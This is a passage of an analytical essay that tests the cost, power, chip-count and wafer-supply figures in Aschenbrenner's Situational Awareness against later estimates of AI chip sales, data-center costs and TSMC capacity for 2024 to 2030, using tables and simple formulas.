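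A new buyer would therefore have to take wafers from other customers, and in 2024 and 2025 the obvious ones were consumer electronics companies. Epoch AI considered logic less of a constraint than memory or packaging in those years, because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers without waiting for new fabs. If TSMC gave one AI developer all 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026, that would be enough for the 2028 cluster in the Rubin-by-compute case but not in the Rubin-by-power case, which needs 550,000.

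By 2027, there will be fewer non-AI wafers for a developer to take. Global Semi Research expects N3 capacity to grow from 200,000 wafers a month to 250,000 during the year, which would mean about 2.7 million wafers. If 86 percent go to AI, about 380,000 will be left for other customers. Even if a developer outbid those customers for every wafer, it would not have enough for the Rubin-by-power cluster.

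Most of the wafers would then have to come from AI's own 2.3 million. The 2028 cluster would need 13 percent of those in the Rubin-by-compute case and 24 percent in the Rubin-by-power case. As with HBM, the largest developers could probably reach those shares, but they would have to buy through a chip designer with enough of TSMC's capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate the allocation, though Amazon has recently gained more N3 capacity for its own chips.

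If the 2028 cluster starts up in the middle of the year, it would depend mainly on wafers that TSMC finishes in 2027 and the first months of 2028. Epoch AI allows about 10 weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator, and developers need more time to install the chips.

### Buying the chips over several years

The shares above assume that a developer buys all its chips in one year. If N3 output stays at 2.0 million wafers a year, the 2028 cluster would take 8 to 14 percent of each year's output with orders spread over two years, or 5 to 9 percent over three. The 2030 cluster would take 78 to 138 percent over two years, or 52 to 92 percent over three, so even three years of orders would leave less than half of N3 output for everyone else.

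TSMC plans to add a lot of capacity. Global Semi Research thinks N3 could pass 300,000 wafers a month in 2028 if three further phases open on time. SemiWiki cites industry estimates of around 200,000 a month for N2 by 2028. That fits TSMC's plan to grow N2 capacity by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, if growth starts from the 2026 average of about 70,000.

TSMC would then make a combined 500,000 N3 and N2 wafers a month, or 6 million a year. The total could be lower, because TSMC may use some of the new N3 phases for N2 instead. At 6 million a year, the 2030 cluster's N3 wafers would be 52 percent of one year's output in the Rubin-by-compute case and 92 percent in the Rubin-by-power case. They would be 17 and 31 percent of three years' output.

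Three years of equal orders would be hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's growth rate, though. If the largest cluster grows by half an order of magnitude a year and a single developer keeps adding to it, most of the computing power arrives near the end:

share added in the last n years = 1 − 10^(−0.5 × n)

The final year accounts for 68 percent of the 2030 cluster and the final two years for 90 percent. If every chip were a Rubin, the final year would need 2.1 million N3 wafers in the Rubin-by-compute case and 3.8 million in the Rubin-by-power case, or 35 to 63 percent of the 6 million wafers a year that TSMC might be making.

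A developer could still order the chips evenly. It would then have two thirds of the 2030 cluster by 2029, when Aschenbrenner's formula requires only a third, but it would have to pay for those chips a year sooner. The oldest would be about three years old when the cluster was complete.

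## Whether the cluster's cost, power and chip count fit together

Aschenbrenner's figures for the 2028 cluster are consistent with one another, but his figures for 2030 ($1 trillion, 100 gigawatts and 100 million H100-equivalents) aren't. At 2026 prices, 100 gigawatts of AI data center would cost $4 trillion to $5 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy only 20 to 25 gigawatts. The chip count roughly matches the power if H100-equivalents are measured at 16-bit precision and comes much closer to the budget if they are measured at 8-bit, but the power and the budget don't match in either case.

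### Cost per H100-equivalent

The first row of the cluster table lists 10,000 H100-equivalents for $500 million, or $50,000 each. The last row lists 100 million for $1 trillion, or $10,000 each. The rows between give only cost ranges, such as "tens of billions" for 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would fit almost any price from $10,000 to $100,000 each. If the price fell by the same percentage from each row to the next, it would be about $33,000 in 2024, $22,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2028. The clusters in those years would then cost $3.3 billion, $22 billion and $150 billion, all within the table's ranges.

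Situational Awareness estimates the $500 million cost of GPT-4's cluster in two ways. The first is to rent 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years, which would cost $440 million to $660 million. The second is to buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, for $250 million, which Aschenbrenner doubles because chips are about half the cost of a cluster. The H100 came out after GPT-4's cluster was built, so the resulting $50,000 per chip fits a cluster from 2023 or 2024 at least as well as one from 2022.

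It is a fair price for those years. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, or about $61,000 in total. His figure includes staff, spare parts and borrowing costs as well as construction.

The cost per H100-equivalent has fallen since then, though more slowly than on the steady path. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical capital cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. At that rate, Stargate Abilene would cost about $36 billion, or around $36,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $22,000 on the steady path. The total is still within the "tens of billions" that Aschenbrenner gave for 2026.

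### The 35 percent assumption

The 2030 cluster has 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's. If prices never changed, it would cost 10,000 times $500 million, or $5 trillion. Getting down to $1 trillion takes a fivefold improvement in the computing power a dollar buys:

cost in 2030 = $5 trillion ÷ (1 + annual improvement)^(years of improvement)

Aschenbrenner assumes an improvement of 35 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 11 over the eight years from 2022 and would make the cluster cost only $0.45 trillion. A cost of $1 trillion requires a fivefold gain, which 22 percent a year would achieve over the same period. At 35 percent, a fivefold gain takes a little over five years, so the $1 trillion figure works only if the improvement starts in late 2024 or early 2025.

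That may be what he had in mind. He thought the H100 was barely better value than the A100, with twice the speed for about twice the price, ignoring 8-bit arithmetic. If value for money stayed flat until 2024 and then improved by 35 percent a year for six years, the cluster would cost $0.83 trillion. New gas plants for 100 gigawatts, which he prices at about $100 billion, bring the total to $0.93 trillion. He doesn't set out this calculation, but it uses his assumptions and comes close to his trillion-dollar figure.

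The hardware evidence he cites supports the lower rate. He guessed that Nvidia's B100, the first Blackwell chip, would offer 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, and he considered it unusually cheap. A gain of 1.5 times every two years is 22 percent a year. He also noted that the best machine-learning chips had improved less than tenfold per dollar in a decade, which is under 26 percent a year, and he expected the improvement to slow, if anything.

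Measurements from later years give more support to the 35 percent figure. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, a gain of 32 percent a year per dollar. Patel says that every two years Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50 to 100 percent, which implies that performance per dollar grows by 22 to 63 percent a year.

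Whether Rubin provides more computing per dollar than Blackwell depends on the precision used. Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) summarizes an October estimate by Bernstein, which puts a GB200 rack at $4.13 million and a Rubin rack at $7.52 million. Both racks have 72 packages, so a Rubin package, including its share of the rack, costs 82 percent more than a Blackwell package. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 60 percent faster, so a dollar buys 12 percent less computing than it did with Blackwell. At 8 bits, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast, so a dollar buys 92 percent more.

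Rack prices are also moving quickly. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports that Bernstein's June estimate for the same Rubin rack was $9.1 million. The firm cut its estimate by 17 percent in four months, largely because it assumed cheaper HBM and less flash storage per rack.

A better chip doesn't guarantee the buyer a better deal, either. Patel has seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, because they can't get enough of anything newer. H100s rented for $2 an hour in 2024, and the usual logic would have put their value at about $1 once Blackwell was plentiful. Aschenbrenner had also said that chips could get more expensive as they became scarce, and a single order for 100 million H100-equivalents would make them scarcer.

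### Power per H100-equivalent

Every row of the cluster table allows one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that the H100s of 2024 needed 1.4 kilowatts each, about half of it for cooling, networking and storage, but he rounds down to one. The Kuwait site rumored for 2026 would need only 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

The power figure is furthest off for 2022. Ten megawatts across 25,000 A100s is 400 watts each, the rated power of the chip alone. With servers, networking and cooling, the cluster probably drew about 22 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner called the 10 megawatts "very roughly" right on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

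By 2024 the figure had fallen to 1.5 kilowatts, judging by Colossus 1, and for the Blackwell sites of 2026 it is around 0.9. SemiAnalysis's figures for individual packages are slightly lower, at 0.75 to 0.85. Stargate Abilene comes to about 0.97 with a 20 percent allowance for cooling and other overhead.

From 2.2 to 0.9 in four years is a fall of 20 percent a year. If it continued, an H100-equivalent would need 0.58 kilowatts in 2028 and 0.37 in 2030:

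10 million × 0.58 kilowatts = 5.8 gigawatts

100 million × 0.37 kilowatts = 37 gigawatts

Pilz and colleagues measured a slightly faster trend, with computing power per watt growing 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 0.9 kilowatts in 2026, the 2030 cluster would need 28 gigawatts. Either way, the cluster would need much less than 100 gigawatts.

But Aschenbrenner expected efficiency gains to become limited once chips used the lowest practical precision, and Rubin's figures partly support this. Bernstein assumes that a Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts and that racks account for 78 percent of a data center's load. On those assumptions, a gigawatt powers 3,557 racks, or 256,000 packages, which is 3.9 kilowatts per package when the whole site's power is counted. That works out to 0.98 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at 16 bits, no better than Blackwell and almost exactly what Aschenbrenner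 assumed. At 8 bits, it is 0.44 kilowatts, ahead of the trend.

One planned site allows even more power per package. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, describes a 140-megawatt data center for 27,500 Rubins, or 5.1 kilowatts each, though some of that may be for other equipment or spare capacity. At the same rate, the 20 million packages in the Rubin-by-compute case would need 102 gigawatts.

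Bernstein's count of 256,000 packages per gigawatt is also well below the 350,000 used in the Rubin-by-power case. At Bernstein's count, the 2028 cluster would have 2.6 million Rubins and the 2030 cluster would have 26 million, the bottom of the range for that case.

### What a gigawatt costs

Cost per watt follows from the other two ratios:

cost per watt = computing power per watt ÷ computing power per dollar

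In Aschenbrenner's table, computing power per watt stays constant while computing power per dollar improves fivefold, so the cost per watt has to fall fivefold, from $50 in 2022 to $10 in 2030. In practice, computing power per watt and per dollar have mostly improved together, because a faster chip does more computation for the same electricity and the same money. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, the leading systems' power doubled each year and their cost grew 1.9-fold each year, so the cost per watt fell by only about 5 percent a year.

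The first row's $50 a watt was also too high. If GPT-4's cluster drew 22 megawatts, its $500 million cost came to about $23 a watt. In 2024 a 150-megawatt cluster of H100s cost around $4 billion, or $27 a watt. Later estimates of the cost per watt are higher.

Epoch AI's $44 billion is for a gigawatt of server power. Its figure is closer to $30 billion for a gigawatt of the whole site's power, which is what Aschenbrenner counts. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion from Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. For Rubin, Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion in June 2026 and $39.5 billion in October. Patel said roughly $50 billion in March.

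| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What $1 trillion buys | Cost of 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, for 2030 | $10 billion | 100 GW | $1 trillion |
| H100 clusters at 2024 prices | $27 billion | 37 GW | $2.7 trillion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | ~$30 billion | 33 GW | $3.0 trillion |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | 29 GW | $3.5 trillion |
| Bernstein for Rubin, October 2026 | $39.5 billion | 25 GW | $4.0 trillion |
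| Bernstein for Rubin, June 2026 | $47.3 billion | 21 GW | $4.7 trillion |
| Patel, March 2026 | ~$50 billion | 20 GW | $5.0 trillion |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | 17–20 GW | $5.0–6.0 trillion |

The cost and power in the 2028 row of Aschenbrenner's table fit together well. The table puts the cost at "hundreds of billions", and 10 gigawatts would cost $395 billion at Bernstein's latest rate and $500 billion at Patel's. Aschenbrenner's text is less consistent. It associates 10 gigawatts with a "$100B+" cluster and mentions a $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were rumored to be planning for 2028. At Bernstein's and Patel's rates, $100 billion would buy 2 to 2.5 gigawatts.

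The figures are hard to reconcile in the last step of the table, where the cluster grows tenfold. If the 2028 cluster costs $400 billion to $500 billion, the next one can cost $1 trillion only if the price of each H100-equivalent falls by a factor of four or five in two years. Aschenbrenner treats the figure as $1 trillion in his cost note and named the cluster after it, although the table's "$1T+" could strictly include $4 trillion.

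The estimates in the table don't all cover the same things. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, Patel said that the usual figure of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt covers only servers, networking and the like, and leaves out the building and the power plant. Bernstein's total of $39.5 billion includes the building: $26.8 billion is for the racks and $12.7 billion for land, construction, power equipment and cooling. Adding Bernstein's $12.7 billion to Patel's range would bring the cost of a gigawatt to $53 billion to $63 billion, and $1 trillion would then buy 16 to 19 gigawatts.

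In the same interview, Patel estimated that adding 100 gigawatts in a year would take $7 trillion to $10 trillion in capital spending. That figure includes buildings and turbines for the larger data centers that would open in the following years, so it isn't the price of one cluster.

### Could a watt cost $10?

Bernstein's breakdown makes $10 a watt look unrealistically low. At $12.7 billion per gigawatt, the land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for 100 gigawatts would cost $1.27 trillion, excluding the racks.

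Aschenbrenner thought chip prices might fall as Nvidia's profit margins shrank, which would lower the cluster's cost per watt without any gain in efficiency. Bernstein prices a Rubin at $55,000 without its memory, and a gigawatt's worth of them at about $14 billion. If Nvidia charged nothing for these chips, a 100-gigawatt cluster would still cost about $2.5 trillion.

Using chips from companies other than Nvidia wouldn't lower the cost much. A Google TPU v7 system costs $2.69 million, about a third of the price of a Rubin rack. But it draws only 80 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data center needs 9,783 of them and costs $39.0 billion, nearly the same as with Rubin. The cheapest design that Bernstein examined, built around OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, costs $34.6 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost about $3.5 trillion.

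Costs could fall by 2030. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* extends trends in price and efficiency to estimate that $2 trillion would buy about 66 gigawatts in that year. That is about $30 billion per gigawatt, so $1 trillion would buy 33 gigawatts and 100 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion. If Bernstein's and Patel's figures fell by 5 percent a year, the rate in Pilz and colleagues' data, 100 gigawatts would cost between $3.2 trillion and $4.1 trillion.

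Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion is meant to be the cost of building the 100-gigawatt cluster, but the two figures fit together only if the $1 trillion is a yearly cost. Epoch AI estimates that owning a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing hardware costs $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. A 100-gigawatt site has room for about 88 gigawatts of hardware, which would cost roughly $750 billion a year. Renting would cost more, at what Patel says is a going rate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year.

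### Which of the 2030 figures agree

The next table fixes one of the three figures at a time and gives the other two for a cluster of Rubins. The ranges come from assuming either 350,000 packages per gigawatt and Patel's $50 billion, or Bernstein's 256,000 packages and $39.5 billion.

| Fixed figure | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 26–28 million | 57–62 million | 20–25 GW | $1 trillion |
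| 100 gigawatts | 100–140 million | 225–310 million | 100 GW | $4–5 trillion |
| 100 million at 16 bits | 100 million | 220 million | 71–98 GW | $3.6–3.9 trillion |
| 100 million at 8 bits | 45 million | 100 million | 32–44 GW | $1.6–1.8 trillion |

At 16 bits, the chip count fits the power but not the budget. A cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need 71 to 98 gigawatts and cost nearly four times the budget. For the cluster to fit the budget, computing power per dollar would have to improve by 37 to 40 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. With Rubin, computing power per dollar fell at this precision.

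At 8 bits, the chip count comes closer to fitting the budget. One trillion dollars already buys around 60 million H100-equivalents, which is within the factor of three that Aschenbrenner allows. An improvement of 13 to 15 percent a year would bring the price of each down to his $10,000 by 2030. The cluster would then draw far less than 100 gigawatts. If it still cost $40 to $50 per watt, it would draw 20 to 25 gigawatts, or at most about 250 watts per H100-equivalent.

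The second combination is more likely, since developers increasingly train at 8 bits or fewer. It also makes the cluster much easier to power. A cluster drawing 20 to 25 gigawatts all year would use about 5 percent of American electricity production instead of over 20 percent.

Aschenbrenner expected developers to use any unexpected gain in efficiency to get more computing from the same power. At 8 bits, as the 100-gigawatt row shows, that would give the cluster 225 million to 310 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the "+4.5 OOMs" he considered possible, but he imagined it costing $1 trillion, or about $3,200 per H100-equivalent. Better efficiency doesn't make a gigawatt of data center cheaper, because the developer still buys as many racks to use the same power. A 100-gigawatt cluster would therefore still cost $4 trillion to $5 trillion.

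### The three cases at 2026 prices

None of the three cases costs $1 trillion. A Rubin and its share of the data center cost about $143,000 on Patel's figures and $154,000 on Bernstein's. The H100s below cost $50,000 each, as in Aschenbrenner's estimate for GPT-4's cluster.

| Case | Accelerators in 2028 | Cost in 2028 | Accelerators in 2030 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 million | $500 billion | 100 million | $5 trillion |
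| Rubin-by-compute | 2 million | $290–310 billion | 20 million | $2.9–3.1 trillion |
| Rubin-by-power | 3.5 million | $500–540 billion | 35 million | $5.0–5.4 trillion |

A $1 trillion Rubin cluster would have 6.5 million to 7 million packages, about a third as many as in the Rubin-by-compute case and a fifth as many as in the Rubin-by-power case. Making them would take 1.0 to 1.1 million N3 wafers, about half of what TSMC can make in a year at its 2026 rate. They would also need about 2 exabytes of HBM, a little under half of world demand in 2026.

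## Whether the world totals agree with the cluster figures

Aschenbrenner's table of world totals is mostly self-consistent, but its prices don't match those in the cluster table. An H100-equivalent costs about $20,000 in every year of the world table, while in the cluster table the cost falls from $50,000 to $10,000. The world table's electricity column covers only the chips sold each year, not older ones still running. Actual sales so far have been close to his numbers, at about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 13 million in 2025.

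### Wafers and shipments

The wafer column gives AI chips as a share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2024. Combined with Aschenbrenner's 35 H100s per wafer, it should reproduce the shipments column:

H100-equivalents = share of capacity × wafers a year × 35

| Year | Share of capacity | With 3.0 million wafers (5 and 3 nm) | With 4.8 million wafers (7 nm included) | Shipments in his table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
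| 2026 | 25% | 26 million | 42 million | tens of millions |
| 2028 | 100% | 105 million | 168 million | ~100 million |
| 2030 | 400% | 420 million | 672 million | many hundreds of millions |

The 2028 row fits only the narrower count, which excludes the 7-nanometer lines. The wording in the other two rows is loose enough to fit both counts. The calculations below therefore use 26 million, 105 million and 420 million, plus 7.5 million for 2024, the middle of his range.

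### The price of an H100-equivalent

Dividing each year's investment by its shipments gives nearly the same price per chip for every year, whereas the cluster table's prices are assumed to fall steadily between 2022 and 2030.

| Year | World investment | Shipments | Price each, world table | Price each, cluster table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 7.5 million | $20,000 | $33,000 |
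| 2026 | $500 billion | 26 million | $19,000 | $22,000 |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 105 million | $19,000 | $15,000 |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 420 million | $19,000 | $10,000 |

The two tables are least consistent in 2030. The largest cluster would contain 24 percent of the year's chips but account for only 12.5 percent of the year's spending. Everyone else would spend $7 trillion on the other 320 million chips, or about $22,000 per chip, more than twice what the cluster's owner would pay. A very large customer can negotiate a discount, but probably not one of more than half.

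Aschenbrenner seems to have scaled wafers and shipments directly with spending. From 2026 on, every row works out to about $670,000 of investment per wafer. The table therefore leaves no room for the 35 percent annual improvement in computing power per dollar that he uses to price the trillion-dollar cluster. With that improvement, and with spending doubling every year, shipments would be:

H100-equivalents = 7.5 million × (2 × 1.35)^(years since 2024)

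This gives 55 million chips in 2026, about 400 million in 2028 and 2.9 billion in 2030. The 2028 and 2030 figures are about four and seven times those in his table. Spending explains a small part of the difference, because doubling $150 billion every year gives $9.6 trillion in 2030, not $8 trillion.

But these totals start from a price that was too low even on his own evidence. Situational Awareness expected Nvidia's data center revenue to reach about $100 billion a year in 2024, with shipments of about 5 million chips, and noted that close to half of data center spending goes on things other than chips. Total spending would then be roughly $200 billion, or $40,000 per Nvidia chip, before counting any other chip designer. His $150 billion estimate is the midpoint of a range that ends at $200 billion. If the price started at $40,000 in 2024 and computing power per dollar improved by 35 percent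 a year, the spending in his table would buy 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 166 million in 2028 and 1.2 billion in 2030.

### Electricity for new and old chips

The United States produces about 4,250 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 485 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner's electricity column is one year's shipments at one kilowatt each, divided by that average:

share of US electricity = shipments × 1 kilowatt ÷ 485 gigawatts

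In 2024, 5 million to 10 million chips would use 1 to 2 percent of US electricity production, and in 2028, 100 million would use 21 percent. Both results match the table in Situational Awareness. In 2030, 420 million chips would use 87 percent, which Situational Awareness rounds up to 100 percent.

The power column in Situational Awareness correctly measures how much power each year's new chips need, but it understates AI's total power use because accelerators run for several years. If shipments grew steadily between the years in the table, companies would ship 205 million H100-equivalents from 2024 through 2028. At one kilowatt each, those would use 42 percent of American electricity production, twice the table's figure for 2028. By 2030 the total would reach 835 million, which would use 172 percent.

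The figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accelerators at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, with the chips alone drawing over 10 gigawatts. A data center needs roughly twice the power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the fleet needed about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. New sites need less, around 0.9 kilowatts in 2026. If that figure kept falling by 20 percent a year, and each year's chips kept their original efficiency, the totals would be much lower.

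| Year | Aschenbrenner's table | New chips, 1 kW each | All chips since 2024, 1 kW each | All chips since 2024, falling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 22% | 42% | 31% |
| 2030 | 100% | 87% | 172% | 83% |

The falling-power column depends on developers using 8-bit arithmetic, since at 16 bits Rubin needs about as much power per H100-equivalent as Blackwell.

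The column uses American production only for scale, but most AI chips run in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China. If that share held, chips in the United States would use about 22 percent of the country's electricity production in 2028 under the falling-power estimate. Aschenbrenner's 20 percent could be about right for the country, because the older chips he left out would roughly offset the efficiency gains and the chips abroad.

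### What companies have actually sold

Epoch AI uses chip designers' revenue, prices and disclosures to estimate sales. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it misses some smaller designers. Most of its estimates for individual chips have an uncertainty range that spans a factor of two.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The total tripled during 2025, and sales that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. Sales were therefore about 13 million in 2025 and 5 million in 2024, with less than 2 million before that. Epoch AI's quarterly data are consistent with these figures, showing sales of 1.6 million for 2022 and 2023 combined and 3.4 million for the first three quarters of 2024.

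Sales for 2026 can be estimated from the fourth quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in that quarter at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total, so the total was about 4.5 million. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would total 33 million H100-equivalents.

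| Year | Aschenbrenner's table | Sales based on Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million | ~5 million |
| 2025 | ~14 million, from steady growth between rows | ~13 million |
| 2026 | ~26 million | ~33 million, if growth continues |

Growth seems to have continued, judging by Google's numbers. Its TPUs accounted for 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

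The 2024 figure is at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range because Nvidia sold about 3.8 million data center accelerators that year instead of the 5 million he expected, and nearly a million of those sold were H20s. The H20 is a weaker model for the Chinese market that counts as only 0.15 of an H100. The earlier packaging estimate also used his 5 million, to get 27 H100s per CoWoS wafer. With 3.8 million, the result is about 20 per wafer, and the 2028 cluster would need nearly 500,000 packaging wafers in the H100 case instead of 370,000. The true number is probably in between, because some of the wafers Nvidia used in 2024 went into chips it sold in 2025.

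His figure of 35 H100s per logic wafer fits the data better. The four American designers used about 177,000 logic wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025. Excluding Huawei's chips, that comes to about 27 H100-equivalents per wafer in 2024 and 34 in 2025.

Situational Awareness says that 2024's chips would be almost enough for the 2028 cluster if one developer got all of them. Actual sales that year would have filled about half of it. Sales in 2025 would have filled it, with 3 million H100-equivalents left over. The 2030 cluster would need five times everything sold through 2025, and about twice the likely total through 2026.

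### Growth in sales and in the installed stock

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that are easy to confuse. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the total stock of chips, which grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. The nine-month doubling time is for new chips sold each quarter since 2024. It therefore leaves out 2023, when, Epoch AI found, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. The stock's growth has also slowed, to 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has data.

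Even 2.5-fold annual growth is faster than the doubling in Aschenbrenner's table. If it continued, sales would reach about 206 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 1.3 billion in 2030, two to three times his numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Once it does, growth will look faster when computing power is measured at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit.

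Epoch AI estimates that spending is also ahead of the table, at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026 instead of $500 billion. For 2027, Aschenbrenner cited an AMD forecast that implied over $700 billion. Dividing $1 trillion by 33 million H100-equivalents gives about $30,000 each, 50% more than the price in his table. Part of the money pays for buildings and power equipment for later chips, so the true price is somewhat lower.

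So far, the industry has spent about twice what Aschenbrenner expected and received perhaps a quarter more computing power than he forecast. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year. At that pace, $1 trillion in 2026 would grow to $8.4 trillion in 2030, close to his figure of $8 trillion, though he started lower and assumed spending would double every year.

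Spending of $8 trillion a year would be hard to sustain, since it would equal nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference. Aschenbrenner thought even $10 trillion a year might become plausible if AGI greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch AI likewise thinks the current growth in computing power can't last without a dramatic change in the economy.

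### The largest cluster's share of the world's chips

In Aschenbrenner's tables the largest cluster grows 3.2-fold a year and world shipments only double. The cluster's size is 1 to 2 percent of a year's shipments in 2024, 4 percent in 2026, 10 percent in 2028 and 24 percent in 2030. If both rates continued, the cluster would match a whole year of world shipments about three years later:

years after 2030 = ln(1 ÷ 0.24) ÷ ln(3.16 ÷ 2) = 3.1

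A developer can build up a cluster over several years, so it could contain more chips than are shipped in one year, but it can't contain more than the total stock. If shipments double every year, the stock is about twice the latest year's shipments, and the cluster would exceed it by 2035. In 2030 the cluster would be 12 percent of the stock, which leaves room for the rival clusters and large inference fleets that Situational Awareness also predicts.

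Aschenbrenner attributes the rising share to consolidation among AI developers, but much of the increase arises because falling computing prices raise the cluster's size in one table but not world shipments in the other. The next table compares his cluster with several estimates of shipments. Its last column extends the growth rates well past 2030 only to show how much they differ.

| Assumption about world shipments | Shipments in 2028 | Shipments in 2030 | Cluster's share in 2028 | Cluster's share in 2030 | Cluster matches a year's shipments |
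|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's table, constant price | 105 million | 420 million | 10% | 24% | 2033 |
| Spending up 70% a year from 2026, value up 30% | 161 million | 790 million | 6% | 13% | 2036 |
| Sales up 2.5-fold a year from 2026 | 206 million | 1.3 billion | 5% | 8% | 2041 |
| His spending, value up 35% a year from $40,000 | 166 million | 1.2 billion | 6% | 8% | 2046 |
| Spending doubles, value up 35% a year from $20,000 | 400 million | 2.9 billion | 2.5% | 3% | 2051 |

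The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate that chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective per year. It is the most cautious of the rows based on recent data. It puts the 2030 cluster at about an eighth of that year's chip shipments, half the share implied by the table in Situational Awareness.

The largest site's share of yearly sales has risen roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. In September 2024 the largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of that year's sales. According to Epoch AI, the record in December 2025 was 470,000, or between 3 and 4 percent. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million, which would be between 4 and 5 percent of 2026 sales. The share may then stop rising for a while, because Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million in January 2028, would be about 4.5 percent of 2027 sales if sales grow 2.5-fold that year.

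Ownership of chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A single developer can't necessarily use all of that share, because these companies rent much of it out and run their own services on the rest.

The developers' own shares matter more for Aschenbrenner's argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. If the two started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five, and after that they could grow only as fast as world production.

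The largest cluster could grow faster than world sales for several years without any one company taking most of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly four times as many as the largest single site, although it spread them across many sites and used them for customers as well as research and training.

### The fleet assumed for 2027

Aschenbrenner's chapter on the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, depends on how many chips those systems could run on. He expects fleets of tens of millions of GPUs by 2027. Training clusters alone would equal more than 10 million A100s, and inference fleets would be much larger.

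The training figure agrees with the cluster table. Epoch AI counts one H100 as 3.2 A100s, so 10 million A100s are about 3.2 million H100s, which matches what his growth formula gives for August 2027. The sites under construction are a few months behind that date. Epoch AI expects a data center in Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, the first site on its list to pass that mark.

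"Tens of millions" of chips is too low for the whole world. The world table in Situational Awareness implies about 100 million H100-equivalents shipped from 2024 through 2027, and growth at the measured rate would bring total sales to about 135 million. For one leading developer, the figure is too high as a count of physical chips but reasonable as a count of A100-equivalents. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 gigawatts. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, 12 gigawatts would support about 11 million H100-equivalents, which equals 34 million A100-equivalents or about 4.3 million Blackwell packages.

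## Whether power or chips would run short first

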